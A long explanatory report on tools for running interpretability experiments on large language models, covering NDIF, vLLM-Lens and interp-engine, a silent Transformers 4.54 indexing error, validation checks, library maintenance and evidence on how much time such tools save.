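Many researchers can share one loaded model because an edit affects only the request that contains it. Users of Anthropic's Garcon couldn't safely share a model this way because they could run any code on the server. Each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive when a copy takes 810 gigabytes.

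Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with ordinary cluster use, where a researcher reserves a machine and loads the model on it. They ran activation patching on 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Meta's OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster rose almost in proportion to the model's size, but on NDIF it was negligible because the model was already loaded. The network added a roughly constant delay to the patching, and NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Not having to load the model would help someone who runs a single short experiment more than someone who loads a model once and uses it all day.

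In a comparison with Petals, an older system that spreads a model over computers contributed by its users, NDIF was about as fast at ordinary predictions and much faster at activation patching. Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer for editing and back, while NDIF edits them on the server and can return only the logit difference. The comparison used private copies of both services, so it doesn't measure how long a researcher waits when NDIF is busy.

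Researchers can lose this advantage by saving too much data. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream activations from all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 4 gigabytes. Downloading them at the 60 megabytes a second available in the Petals test would take more than a minute, while a logit difference is only a few bytes.

Network delays also add up across requests, so it makes sense to put many patches in each one. Repeating the theorist's 180-run sweep on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, would take 1,200 runs if the sentence were again 15 tokens long.

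### NDIF's models and access rules

NDIF is free, but only educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use its computing resources, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the hosted models as "open for public use", which a researcher elsewhere could easily misread. *Remote Execution*, from the documentation for the probing library lmprobe, warns that access is for US-based users. A European pilot, eDIF, has tried a similar service, and any institution with enough GPUs can install NDIF's free server code.

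NDIF's selection of models is small and changes. In April 2026, its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* showed Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, the much older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. A June copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Warm presumably means that NDIF has to load the model before the experiment can start. The two warm models came out in 2024 and January 2025, so a researcher who wants to study a more recent large model depends on NDIF's offer to deploy other models on demand.

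Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues promise researchers "no engineering burden". Eligible researchers whose model is on the list do need almost no engineering to run it. NDIF also has a browser application, Workbench, that needs no code. Researchers still have to design and check their experiments.

### How vLLM-Lens keeps track of requests

Researchers with access to GPUs can run a large model themselves with vLLM-Lens, a free plug-in for vLLM. Alan Cooney developed it, according to its package page, *vLLM-lens*, and the UK AI Security Institute's repository hosts the code. According to the announcement, *vLLM-Lens* (April 2026), its developers wanted to study models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where other researchers had found behaviour that they didn't see in smaller models. The developers found that other tools couldn't run these models or ran them too slowly.

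vLLM-Lens is mainly for two kinds of experiment. A probe is a small classifier that reads an activation and predicts something about it, such as whether the model is lying. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a certain behaviour.

The plug-in attaches to vLLM at three points. When a request arrives, the plug-in checks for extra instructions, such as `output_residual_stream` with a list of layers, and sets up the hooks. If the researcher wants steering, it also sends the steering vector to the GPUs.

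Handling each request separately is difficult while the model is running, because vLLM has combined the requests. vLLM records where each request starts and which request it is. For requests with 15, 9 and 20 tokens, the boundaries are 0, 15, 24 and 44. If only the 9-token request asks for steering, vLLM-Lens adds the vector to rows 15 to 23 and leaves the other 35 rows unchanged. When tensor parallelism gives several GPUs the same residual stream, vLLM-Lens adds the vector on all of them but reads activations from only one.

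Before vLLM returns the finished text, the plug-in collects the activations for that request. It also removes the extra ones, since vLLM often processes a few more tokens than the answer needs.

vLLM-Lens lets a researcher question a model and run probes on it at the same time. Previously, people often generated the conversation with vLLM, then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's Transformers library to read its activations. vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for testing models, so researchers can use a probe to score an existing test.

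### The vLLM-Lens benchmark

To compare speeds, the developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, using prompts from the public Alpaca dataset, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. For libraries that don't set a batch size automatically, they started with 512 prompts at a time and halved the number until the batch fit in GPU memory.

| Tool | Time relative to vLLM-Lens | If vLLM-Lens takes 10 minutes |
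|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| nnsight's vLLM version (0.6.3) | 10.6 | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 | 7 hours 28 minutes |

vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than vLLM with no activations saved, so most of its speed comes from vLLM.

The nnsight result is the least likely to still hold. Its developers were already preparing a faster version. In a provisional test, that version matched the speed of vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. nnsight has had several releases since 0.6.3. The TransformerLens figure may also be out of date, because version 3.0 came out the same month.

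The vLLM-Lens paper also admits that the tool's developers had tuned it on Isambard, the cluster where they ran the comparison, and that they didn't test nnsight's remote execution. But it suggests that the test understates the benefit for audits that apply different probes and steering vectors to different requests at once. The task suits vLLM-Lens because it involves generating a lot of text and reading only one layer. The comparison is therefore little help in predicting how the tools would perform in a patching experiment on a 15-token sentence, which generates no text.

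OPT-30B takes about 60 gigabytes, so this test didn't require splitting a model. A separate one did. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, using machines with four H100s each:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
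| GLM 5, at one byte per parameter | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory when it was also tested on several machines, so there are no times to compare these with, though they are still impressive. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the Kimi K2.5 evaluation costs less than $4. Loading the model and getting four machines to work together would probably cost more, and researchers have to do that themselves because vLLM-Lens doesn't handle it.

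The main drawback is that vLLM-Lens can read and change only the residual stream. The theorist couldn't use it unmodified to study GPT-2's name movers, which are individual attention heads. Adding a hook means editing the source code. The developers report that coding agents can do this fairly easily but struggle to reason about vLLM's internals. A theorist who can't read the edited code would have trouble knowing whether the agent had put the hook in the right place.

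Other projects do parts of the same job. IBM's *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) reads or changes internal states that the user lists in a configuration file. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool that captures more, vLLM itself can now save the residual stream at selected layers to files. This is enough to train a probe, but it doesn't let the researcher intervene.

### interp-engine

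Neuronpedia built interp-engine to run the experiments on its own website and released it at the end of August 2026. It uses vLLM by default. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard hook points, including some in attention, that have the same names in every architecture. This gives researchers using vLLM some of the uniformity that TransformerLens offers on smaller models.

Lin claims that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, it ran the Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's analyses, about 7 times faster than Transformers and gave the same outputs. Throughput usually counts tokens from all the requests an engine is handling, so the 40-fold figure is probably more relevant to someone running thousands of prompts, and the 7-fold figure to someone waiting for a single plot.

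These are Neuronpedia's own measurements, and the announcement doesn't compare interp-engine with vLLM-Lens. A large speed difference in reading the residual stream would be surprising, because both tools run on vLLM and vLLM-Lens already comes within about 20% of vLLM's full speed. The better reason to choose interp-engine is its wider range of hook points. Neuronpedia has also checked interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models, and these checks exposed errors in other tools.

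interp-engine includes a calculator that does the memory arithmetic. The researcher chooses a model and the activations to read, and the calculator suggests the smallest suitable GPU, estimates how many requests it can handle at once and provides the loading code. Lin also expects researchers to use the library through coding agents, by telling the agent to use it.

### Choosing where to run the experiment

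| Route | Model size | What the researcher can do | Where the prompts go | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Up to 671 billion parameters in June 2026, for listed models | Most nnsight experiments | NDIF's servers | The model isn't available, or the researcher isn't eligible |
| vLLM-Lens | Up to a trillion parameters in its developers' tests | Read and steer the residual stream | The researcher's own or rented machines | The experiment needs a different hook |
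| interp-engine | More than 50 checked models | Read and change activations at 34 points | The researcher's own or rented machines | The model is new and nobody has checked it |
| A modified inference engine | Whatever the team's hardware can run | Whatever its engineers build | The team's own or rented machines | The code attaches activations to the wrong tokens |

NDIF is the obvious choice for a theorist at a US university who wants to patch attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B. The theorist can develop the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter version first, since the component names are the same. NDIF can also compute gradients, which attribution patching needs. vLLM is built to generate text and doesn't normally compute gradients.

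Privacy can rule out NDIF, because a researcher testing for deception may have confidential transcripts or unpublished test questions that shouldn't leave the institution. Running vLLM-Lens or interp-engine on the institution's own GPUs keeps this data in-house.

The researcher also has to do more of the checking. An NDIF outage is obvious immediately, but a mistake in matching activations to requests is easy to miss because it still produces a plausible plot. One quick test is to run ten prompts separately, then together, and compare the activations, which should match apart from small rounding differences.

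Engineers at funded organisations built all three tools. NDIF has a grant from the US National Science Foundation, a development team at Northeastern University and computers at the University of Illinois. The British government pays for the institute behind vLLM-Lens, and Neuronpedia needed interp-engine for its own service. Outside researchers benefit from this work, but what they can do with the tools depends on what those organisations needed. vLLM-Lens is excellent for running lie detectors on very large models because its developers do that kind of work. A theorist with a question about attention heads in Kimi K2.5 would still need GPUs and someone who can write the hook.

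## Checking the tools for errors and keeping them maintained

An update to an underlying library can make a working experiment return wrong numbers without an error message. Researchers studying Llama and Qwen models ran into this in July 2025, when Hugging Face released version 4.54 of Transformers, the library that nnsight and nnterp are built on.

### The Transformers 4.54 error

Before version 4.54, a Llama layer returned a tuple, and researchers using nnsight wrote `output[0]` to get the activations. Since that version, the layer has returned a plain array, as GPT-2's layers now do, so the same code selects the first text in the batch instead.

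Suppose a toy model processes a batch of two prompts with three tokens each, and each token's activations have two entries. The first prompt's activations are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and the second's are (7, 8), (9, 10) and (11, 12). To get the last token's activations for each prompt, a researcher writes `output[0][:, -1]`, where the colon means "all" and −1 means "last".

| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
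|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | Both prompts | The first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | The last token of each prompt: (5, 6) and (11, 12) | The last entry of each token in the first prompt: 2, 4 and 6 |
| The average of those numbers | 8.5 | 4 |

Nothing about the number 4 would make anyone suspicious.

The change would do more damage to a patching experiment. Suppose the theorist repeats the sweep over layers and positions on Llama-3.1-8B, with a single 15-token prompt, and patches position p by overwriting `output[0][:, p]`. With the new version, this overwrites only entry p of the 4,096 entries in each token's vector. Because p is never more than 14, that entry always exists, so the code raises no indexing error. Nearly every patch would give a recovery close to 0, and the theorist might conclude that the model stores the name somewhere else.

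Whether anyone notices the error depends on small coding habits. If the theorist had written out the third index, as in `output[0][:, p, :]`, the program would have stopped, because the selected array has only two dimensions. But code that sets all of `output[0]` to zero works correctly in both versions when there is only one prompt, so a quick trial would pass and the error would appear only when the researcher moved to a batch.

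Dumas doesn't list the experiments that the change silently broke, so the number of published results it affected is unknown. nnterp's loading tests caught the change on the first day.

Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025) advertised shorter and more readable code for Llama models. None of the six "Breaking changes" listed in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0* mentions the change in what a layer returns. That change probably came from a clean-up that moved the handling of optional outputs, such as attention patterns, out of the model code. Nothing broke for most of Hugging Face's users, because people who only generate text never look at a layer's output. A later change was much easier to deal with. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0* announced that an internal function had been removed and that any code calling it would fail. Even a researcher who missed the announcement would get an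 error.

GPT-2's attention components still return a tuple, according to NDIF's current instructions for nnsight, so `[0]` is correct for them but wrong for the model's layers. Old examples still use it on layers. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability*, a set of third-party instructions for coding agents, reads a GPT-2 layer with `output[0]` and labels the result as if it still had a batch dimension. Open Skill Index's *Skillshub nnsight* uses the same index on a Llama layer. With a recent version of Transformers, an agent that followed either example would repeat the error in a new experiment.

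### Copies, altered weights and experts

TransformerLens avoided this kind of change for years by running its own copies of models, but a copy can introduce its own errors. The commit history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* includes a typical fix. The library had been converting attention probabilities to the number format in the model's settings, even when the values they were about to multiply were in a more precise format. Automated tests run only 66% of the old system's main file, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*.

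Even a perfect copy of a model can mislead a researcher who doesn't know which weights it uses. The old TransformerLens, for example, folded the learned scale of the final normalisation step into the matrix that produces the logits. Suppose the scale is (0.5, 2) and the matrix has the row (1, 1) for "Mary". Before scaling, head A contributes (3, 0) and head B contributes (0, 1). With folded weights, the row becomes (0.5, 2), so A adds 1.5 to the logit and B adds 2. A researcher who uses the raw weights and forgets the scale gets 3 for A and 1 for B, and wrongly concludes that A is more important.

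TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns about this and recommends folded weights for direct logit attribution and the logit lens. But folded weights are wrong for Tuned Lens, a library that improves on the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, because Tuned Lens applies the final normalisation itself. Its tutorial therefore switches folding off. Compatibility mode also overwrites the raw weights, and the researcher has to reload the model to get them back. Two plots in the same notebook can therefore come from different weights, depending on the order in which the researcher ran the code.

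Small numerical differences matter more in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral. Each layer of these models has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.5001 and 0.5000, a 16-bit number format rounds both to 0.5, so a tiny difference between two implementations can send the token to a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* describes tests in which Mixtral's logits at half precision had an absolute error with a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible next to a logit difference of 3.5, but a few tokens can still have much larger errors. *Special Cases* suggests leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise format.

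Other libraries have had such faults too. Neuronpedia found incorrect outputs in other engines while checking interp-engine on more than 50 models, and it helped fix them. Lin doesn't name the engines or say how large the errors were, and he was announcing a competing engine, so he had a reason to mention their faults. But the comparison scripts are public, so the other developers and researchers choosing a tool can check his claim.

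### Five checks before trusting a plot

A researcher can catch most of these errors in an afternoon. The order matters, because each check assumes that the earlier ones have passed.

A researcher can check a tool's version of a model by comparing its logits with the original model's. The researcher loads the original directly in Transformers and runs the same tokens through both versions, including any start marker that the tool adds. If the tool has centred the logits, the researcher should compare probabilities instead.

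The two sets of numbers will rarely match exactly, so the researcher needs a tolerance. MaxText, a library for training language models, gives people who add a model two possible targets. One is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, of at most 0.0001. The other is an absolute and a relative tolerance of 0.01 each, which normally means

|copy − original| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |original|.

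For a logit of 15, this allows an error of 0.16. If the logits for "Mary" and "John" were both about 15 and had errors in opposite directions, the logit difference could be off by 0.32, almost a tenth of the 3.5 the theorist is trying to explain. The KL target is probably better for interpretability, and a researcher who uses logit differences should compare those directly as well.

If the two versions give different numbers, the researcher can rerun both in 64-bit precision to tell rounding from a programming error. A 64-bit number carries about nine more decimal digits than a 32-bit one, so a difference due to rounding should shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions, while one due to a programming error will stay about the same size. TransformerLens users can also set `no_processing=True`, which keeps the old hook names but leaves the weights raw. If the error then disappears, the weight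 processing caused it.

Matching logits show that the model runs correctly, but a hook can still read the wrong part of it. The researcher should print the shape of every activation the experiment uses, with at least two prompts in the batch. For two 15-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, the residual stream should have shape (2, 15, 768). Because the three numbers differ, a missing or swapped dimension is easy to see.

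nnterp's loading tests cover this for layer outputs and attention probabilities. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* is frank about the limits. Some models transform the attention probabilities again after the point where nnterp reads them, so the numbers can have the right shape and the right sum without being the ones the model uses. The command `print_source()` shows where in the model's code the hook sits, but someone has to read that code.

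Users can test an intervention tool by making a change that should do nothing, then one that should do a lot. The simplest null intervention reads an activation and writes it straight back, which should leave the logits exactly the same.

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two good checks on a rewrite of a published method, the Jacobian Lens, to run without a GPU. The method multiplies an activation by a matrix J before converting it into predictions. When J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result should be identical to the ordinary logit lens, and the largest difference was 0. The author also nudged the actual network and compared the effect with the gradient. The relative error was less than one in a million. These checks matter especially for a failed replication, because readers would otherwise reasonably suspect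 the new code. They don't show that the author chose the right prompts or read the results correctly.

The null intervention would miss the Transformers 4.54 error, though, because code that reads the wrong numbers and writes them back to the same wrong place also changes nothing. The large intervention has to be specific enough to catch it. With two prompts in the batch, the researcher can set the activation at position 10 of the first prompt to zero. Predictions from position 10 onwards in that prompt should change. Those at positions 0 to 9 should stay the same, since information in these models never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. Predictions for the second prompt should also stay the same. With the tuple error, the edit would reach earlier tokens too and change their predictions.

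Repeating a result in a second library is a good way to locate a fault, because it can remove a layer of software. nnterp's PyPI page asks people who report a bug to reproduce it in plain nnsight, which removes nnterp, and to check that the model loads in Transformers, which also removes nnsight.

nnterp, nnsight and the new TransformerLens all run Hugging Face's code, so if that code is wrong, all three will give the same wrong answer. A match between them is therefore weaker evidence that a result is right than a match with the old `HookedTransformer`, which is a separate implementation, for the models it covers. The maintainers plan to remove `HookedTransformer`, and researchers will then lose an independent check. interp-engine could partly replace it, since it normally runs models through vLLM.

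The researcher should fix the version of each library and of the model, and save the exact versions with the results. Transformers went from 4.54 in July 2025 to 5.22 at the end of October 2026 (Releasebot, *transformers Updates & Release Notes*, 2026), so a notebook that installs the latest version will soon be running on different code. nnterp warns users if nobody has tested it with their combination of nnsight and Transformers, and provides a command to run the tests locally.

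Pinning versions also keeps old bugs in place. The sensible compromise is to keep the same versions during a project, upgrade between projects, and then repeat the other four checks.

### Who maintains the libraries

The libraries' developers have to do this kind of checking for every model they support whenever Transformers changes. For TransformerLens, one person at a time has done much of that work.

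In 2025, its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work on what became version 3, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. At that rate, a full year of Meyer's work would cost $60,000, less than a fifth of the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement for an interpretability research engineer. (The appeal doesn't say whether the two months were full-time.)

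Nanda, who no longer worked on the library, suggested that Meyer apply and funded the two months. He disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Another supporter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, wrote that more than 500 public repositories depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Ali was urging others to donate, and the count probably includes abandoned student projects, but it leaves out private code. If it is roughly right, the $10,000 came to about $20 for each dependent repository.

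Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. He then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson is a software engineer with ten years' experience, mostly in business software. He had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, heard about TransformerLens from him, and started contributing in late 2025. The handover went well, as Larson released version 3.0 about two months after taking over, but it depended on Meyer knowing someone suitable and willing.

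Larson inherited two systems in one repository, the old copies and the new adapters, and both need repairs. Even the layer that translates old hook names into new ones has what he calls "a real maintenance cost". TransformerLens describes adding an architecture as "mostly bookkeeping", but the exceptions require knowledge of the particular model. Gemma's code already scales the token embeddings, so a contributor who adds the scaling to the adapter will apply it twice. DeepSeek's models compress their keys and values in a way that leaves no clean place for some of the usual hooks.

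nnsight and SAELens have organisations behind them. NDIF's grant and university team make nnsight less dependent on one person, although grants end and students graduate. The same team's site now hosts nnterp's documentation. Decode Research, which develops SAELens, needs working tools for Neuronpedia. The projects also lean on each other. Ali's list of organisations with code that depended on TransformerLens included Decode Research, so a gap in Meyer's funding could have caused problems there as well.

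### Whether the work moved or disappeared

The tools have moved engineering work from research teams to a few maintainers, and have also greatly reduced the total. If 500 projects each needed one day to adapt to a new version of Transformers, the work would take 500 days in all. If a maintainer could make the same repair in the library in two weeks, nearly all of that labour would disappear. The reduction is largest for work that is identical for everyone, such as matching component names or comparing a model's logits with the original's. A maintainer is also likely to do this work better than a theorist who has never done it before.

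The Transformers 4.54 error was often in researchers' own notebooks, where they had written `[0]` to get a layer's output, and nnsight's maintainers could not correct those notebooks. nnterp offered a safer way to get the output, but it helped only the people who used it. Every team still has to check its own indexing and choice of weights, and a conceptual researcher without an engineer has to know that these checks exist.

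A mistake in a shared library can affect hundreds of projects, and two teams that use the library to reproduce each other's results will reproduce the mistake too. An engineer's mistake in a private codebase affects only one team, which may well find it because the person who wrote the code works nearby. But a shared library has more users who might notice a mistake, as long as some of them check its output against another source.

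## How much time the tools save

A shared library can save hundreds of days of labour across all the projects that use it, but this total doesn't say how much sooner any one researcher gets a result. Claims that a tool is fast can refer to three different quantities:

- Computing time is how long the machines run.
- Coding time is how long someone spends writing and correcting the program.
- Idea-to-test time, from hypothesis to result, includes the other two, as well as learning the tool, choosing prompts, checking the output and working out what a plot means.

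Most published figures are about computing time or coding time. The benchmark in which *vLLM-Lens* was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens measured computing time on one task. Using nnsight saves four lines of code out of 16, which is a rough indication of the coding time saved. There is very little evidence about how long it takes to get from an idea to a test, which is what a conceptual researcher cares about most.

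### From a faster step to a faster project

Some arithmetic shows how much a faster step can help. Let f be the share of a project's time that a tool affects, and s the number of times faster it makes that share. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − f, and the affected part now takes f/s. Therefore

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Amdahl's law limits how much a project gains from speeding up one step. If extracting activations takes 10% of a project's time and becomes 44.8 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/44.8), or about 1.11. Instant extraction would also give 1.11, to two decimal places, because the other 90% of the work remains.

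| Share of the project affected | That share is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 44.8 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.59 | 5.00 |

Suppose a theorist's project takes 80 hours, with 8 spent waiting for computation, 24 on coding and 48 on everything else. (These numbers are invented.) Making the computation 44.8 times faster saves just under 8 hours, while a library that halves the coding time saves 12.

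A tool takes time to learn and check. If this time is a share c of the original project time, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c), where f is the share of the project the tool speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share. A tool that makes 30% of a project ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.37 when c is zero, but only 1.20 when c is 10%. When c is 27%, the tool saves no time. Someone who uses the tool for a second project has already done most of the learning and checking, so a study of first-time users will probably understate the long-run benefit.

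The formula assumes that the researcher does the same work with and without the tool, but this is often false. A theorist who gets a plot in ten seconds may try five more prompts, and the project may take just as long but produce a better answer. On the other hand, a run that finishes overnight takes many hours of computing time but almost none of the researcher's attention.

### The eDIF pilot

The closest thing to a measurement of how long it takes to go from an idea to a test comes from *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025), which describes the European pilot of a service like NDIF. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, as part of a master's programme. The team received 29 applications and chose 16 researchers from seven countries, based on their expertise in interpretability, their need for heavy computation, and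 whether the team's hardware could run their experiments.

The server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. GPT-2 Small used one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used two, and a 70-billion-parameter one used five. GPT-2 Small's parameters take only about a quarter of a gigabyte, but the software couldn't share a GPU between models, so the rest of that GPU's memory was wasted.

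Participants got tutorial notebooks on setting up access, gender bias in a model's output, and "protective instinct" in its neurons, then worked on their own questions. They used activation patching and the logit lens most, but also trained probes, traced circuits and worked with sparse autoencoders. Requests rose from a handful a day in mid-May to over 700 on one day in late June.

Downloading activations from the service sometimes took up to 30 minutes, and a wait that long cancels most of the time a preloaded model saves. The server was unstable at times, some runs stopped before finishing, and models split over several GPUs occasionally crashed. Participants asked for automatic retries and better handling of lost connections. Heithoff and colleagues considered the error rate acceptable for a pilot at a small institution, which seems fair.

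About half of the respondents estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time. Another 33% estimated 30–50%, and one participant reported more than 50%. Saving a fraction r of the time makes the work 1 / (1 − r) times as fast, so a 30% saving makes it about 1.43 times as fast.

| Estimated time saved | Share of respondents | Speed-up | People, if six replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | About half | 1.11 to 1.43 | 3 |
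| 30–50% | 33% | 1.43 to 2 | 2 |
| More than 50% | One person | More than 2 | 1 |

The last column is an inference, because Heithoff and colleagues don't give the number of respondents. Six respondents would fit the 33% (two of six), the 83.3% who said they had partly integrated the service into their research (five of six), and the average rating of 4.2 out of 5 (25 points in total). Twelve could produce similar percentages, but 12 replies from 16 participants would hardly match the "relatively low" participation in the feedback that they describe.

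With so few participants, the average depends heavily on those who didn't reply. Taking the midpoint of each range, and 60% for the last person, gives an average saving of 33%, or a speed-up of 1.5. If the ten missing participants saved nothing, the average falls to 12.5% and the speed-up to 1.14. However, they may have found the service useful and been too busy to reply.

There was also no control group, and Heithoff and colleagues don't say what respondents were comparing eDIF with. One respondent may have been comparing it with a university cluster that had a long queue, and another with a laptop running TransformerLens. The organisers were planning to expand the service and had applied for funding, so they had an interest in a good result.

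The sample doesn't closely represent conceptual researchers who lack an engineer. The participants were already interpretability researchers, and many could presumably write a hook. A theorist might save more time because the tools would spare them more engineering work, or less because they have no backlog of experiments waiting for a GPU. Participants also worked mainly with GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, which many researchers can run without a remote service. Savings on the 70-billion-parameter model could be much larger.

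The formula also provides a check on these estimates, because a tool can't save more than the share of the project it affects. Someone who really saved 30% must have been spending at least 30% of their time on work that eDIF sped up. That is believable for researchers chosen for their heavy computing needs, but less so for a theorist who spends most of the week thinking about which prompts to compare.

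### How far people misjudge their own speed

People can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools.

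Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes ten hours without AI would take almost twelve with it, and the programmers would think it had taken eight.

If eDIF's users had misjudged their time by the same proportion, a reported saving of 30% would really be a loss of about 4% (0.70 × 1.19 / 0.80 = 1.04). There is no reason to expect the same error for a hosted model, and users can easily notice the time they save by not having to load 140 gigabytes of parameters. But the trial shows that even experienced people can misjudge the time their own work takes by enough to eliminate most of eDIF's reported savings.

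The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer AI tools from August 2025, and ten of the original programmers took part. Their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, but still warns that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

### What slowed down the philosophers

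Before building PatchLens, its developers at Northeastern University gave a logit lens tutorial to thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine learning research. The students ran Llama-3.1-8B on NDIF from a prepared notebook, so they had no model to load and little code to write. *PatchLens* reports that nine out of ten found signs of interesting behaviour with their own prompts. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in the middle layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

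The student was still unsure how to draw a general conclusion from this. Another student made so many versions of a prompt that there were too many graphs to look at, and a third had to rewrite a prompt about rhyme because the model was more likely to output a common word that didn't rhyme. The developers concluded that the barrier was experiment design, not the technique, though the students also struggled with chains of Python calls.

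These students got a first plot quickly, but most of the work of testing an idea remained, so their idea-to-test time, as defined here, had barely fallen. Even with a faster server, they would still have needed to choose a set of occupations, decide what would count as a stereotype and compare it with a suitable control.

The developers later compared PatchLens with an established teaching tool, Transformer Explainer, in a study of 61 non-experts. The results on learning were inconclusive, but 21 of the 32 PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The study didn't measure research time, though writing one's own prompt is at least a first step towards testing an idea.

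### Training programmes

AI safety courses, most of which use free tools, have taught many newcomers to run interpretability experiments. How much the tools contributed is unclear, because the courses also provide teachers, classmates, deadlines and computers, and they choose their students carefully.

ARENA's eighth programme, held in London in May and June 2026, spent one week on transformers and interpretability, including TransformerLens, sparse autoencoders and the indirect object identification task. The 26 people who finished estimated that learning this material equally well on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks. Their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

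The 2.4 weeks is an estimate of what the teaching added. It is weak evidence about the value of TransformerLens, because a person studying alone could have used the same tools. Earlier groups estimated 3.5 weeks and then 3.2, so the advantage over studying alone seems to have shrunk. ARENA doesn't explain why, but better AI assistants could have made self-study easier, or this more academic group may have been more confident about learning alone.

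These are again self-estimates, and some participants said that they and others had covered only about half of the week's intended material. One wrote that the course's main benefit was the structure and motivation that made the learning happen at all, rather than speed.

*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time course built on the same curriculum, estimated their chance of finishing it on their own at 41.8% on average. Nine of 19 put it at 30% or lower. The curriculum and the libraries were free, so access can't have been the main obstacle.

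"Time saved" isn't a meaningful number for people who would never have finished their projects without the tools. For example, a student with a laptop can study Llama 3.1 405B through NDIF, which they couldn't have done before. A study that measures only completed projects would miss this benefit, which may be the most important one.

In 2024, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, heard back from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Ten per cent said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These effects are much larger than any reported for a library. But the alumni worked on many subjects besides interpretability, and 72% considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, while 82% said the same of their peers.

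Alumni may also succeed because the programs select strong applicants. MATS now receives about 2,200 applications for around 120 places, and ARENA had 571 applicants for its 2026 course and tested their programming. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a model to predict which fellows would publish from their applications alone. In four cohorts of 21 to 87 people, given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the model would pick the right one about three times in four (it scored between 0.72 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

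MATS tested each model on the same people it was fitted to, so the results probably overstate how predictable publication is. For the most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was the score for an applicant's earlier publications. Some fellows would therefore probably have published even without a mentor or a convenient library.

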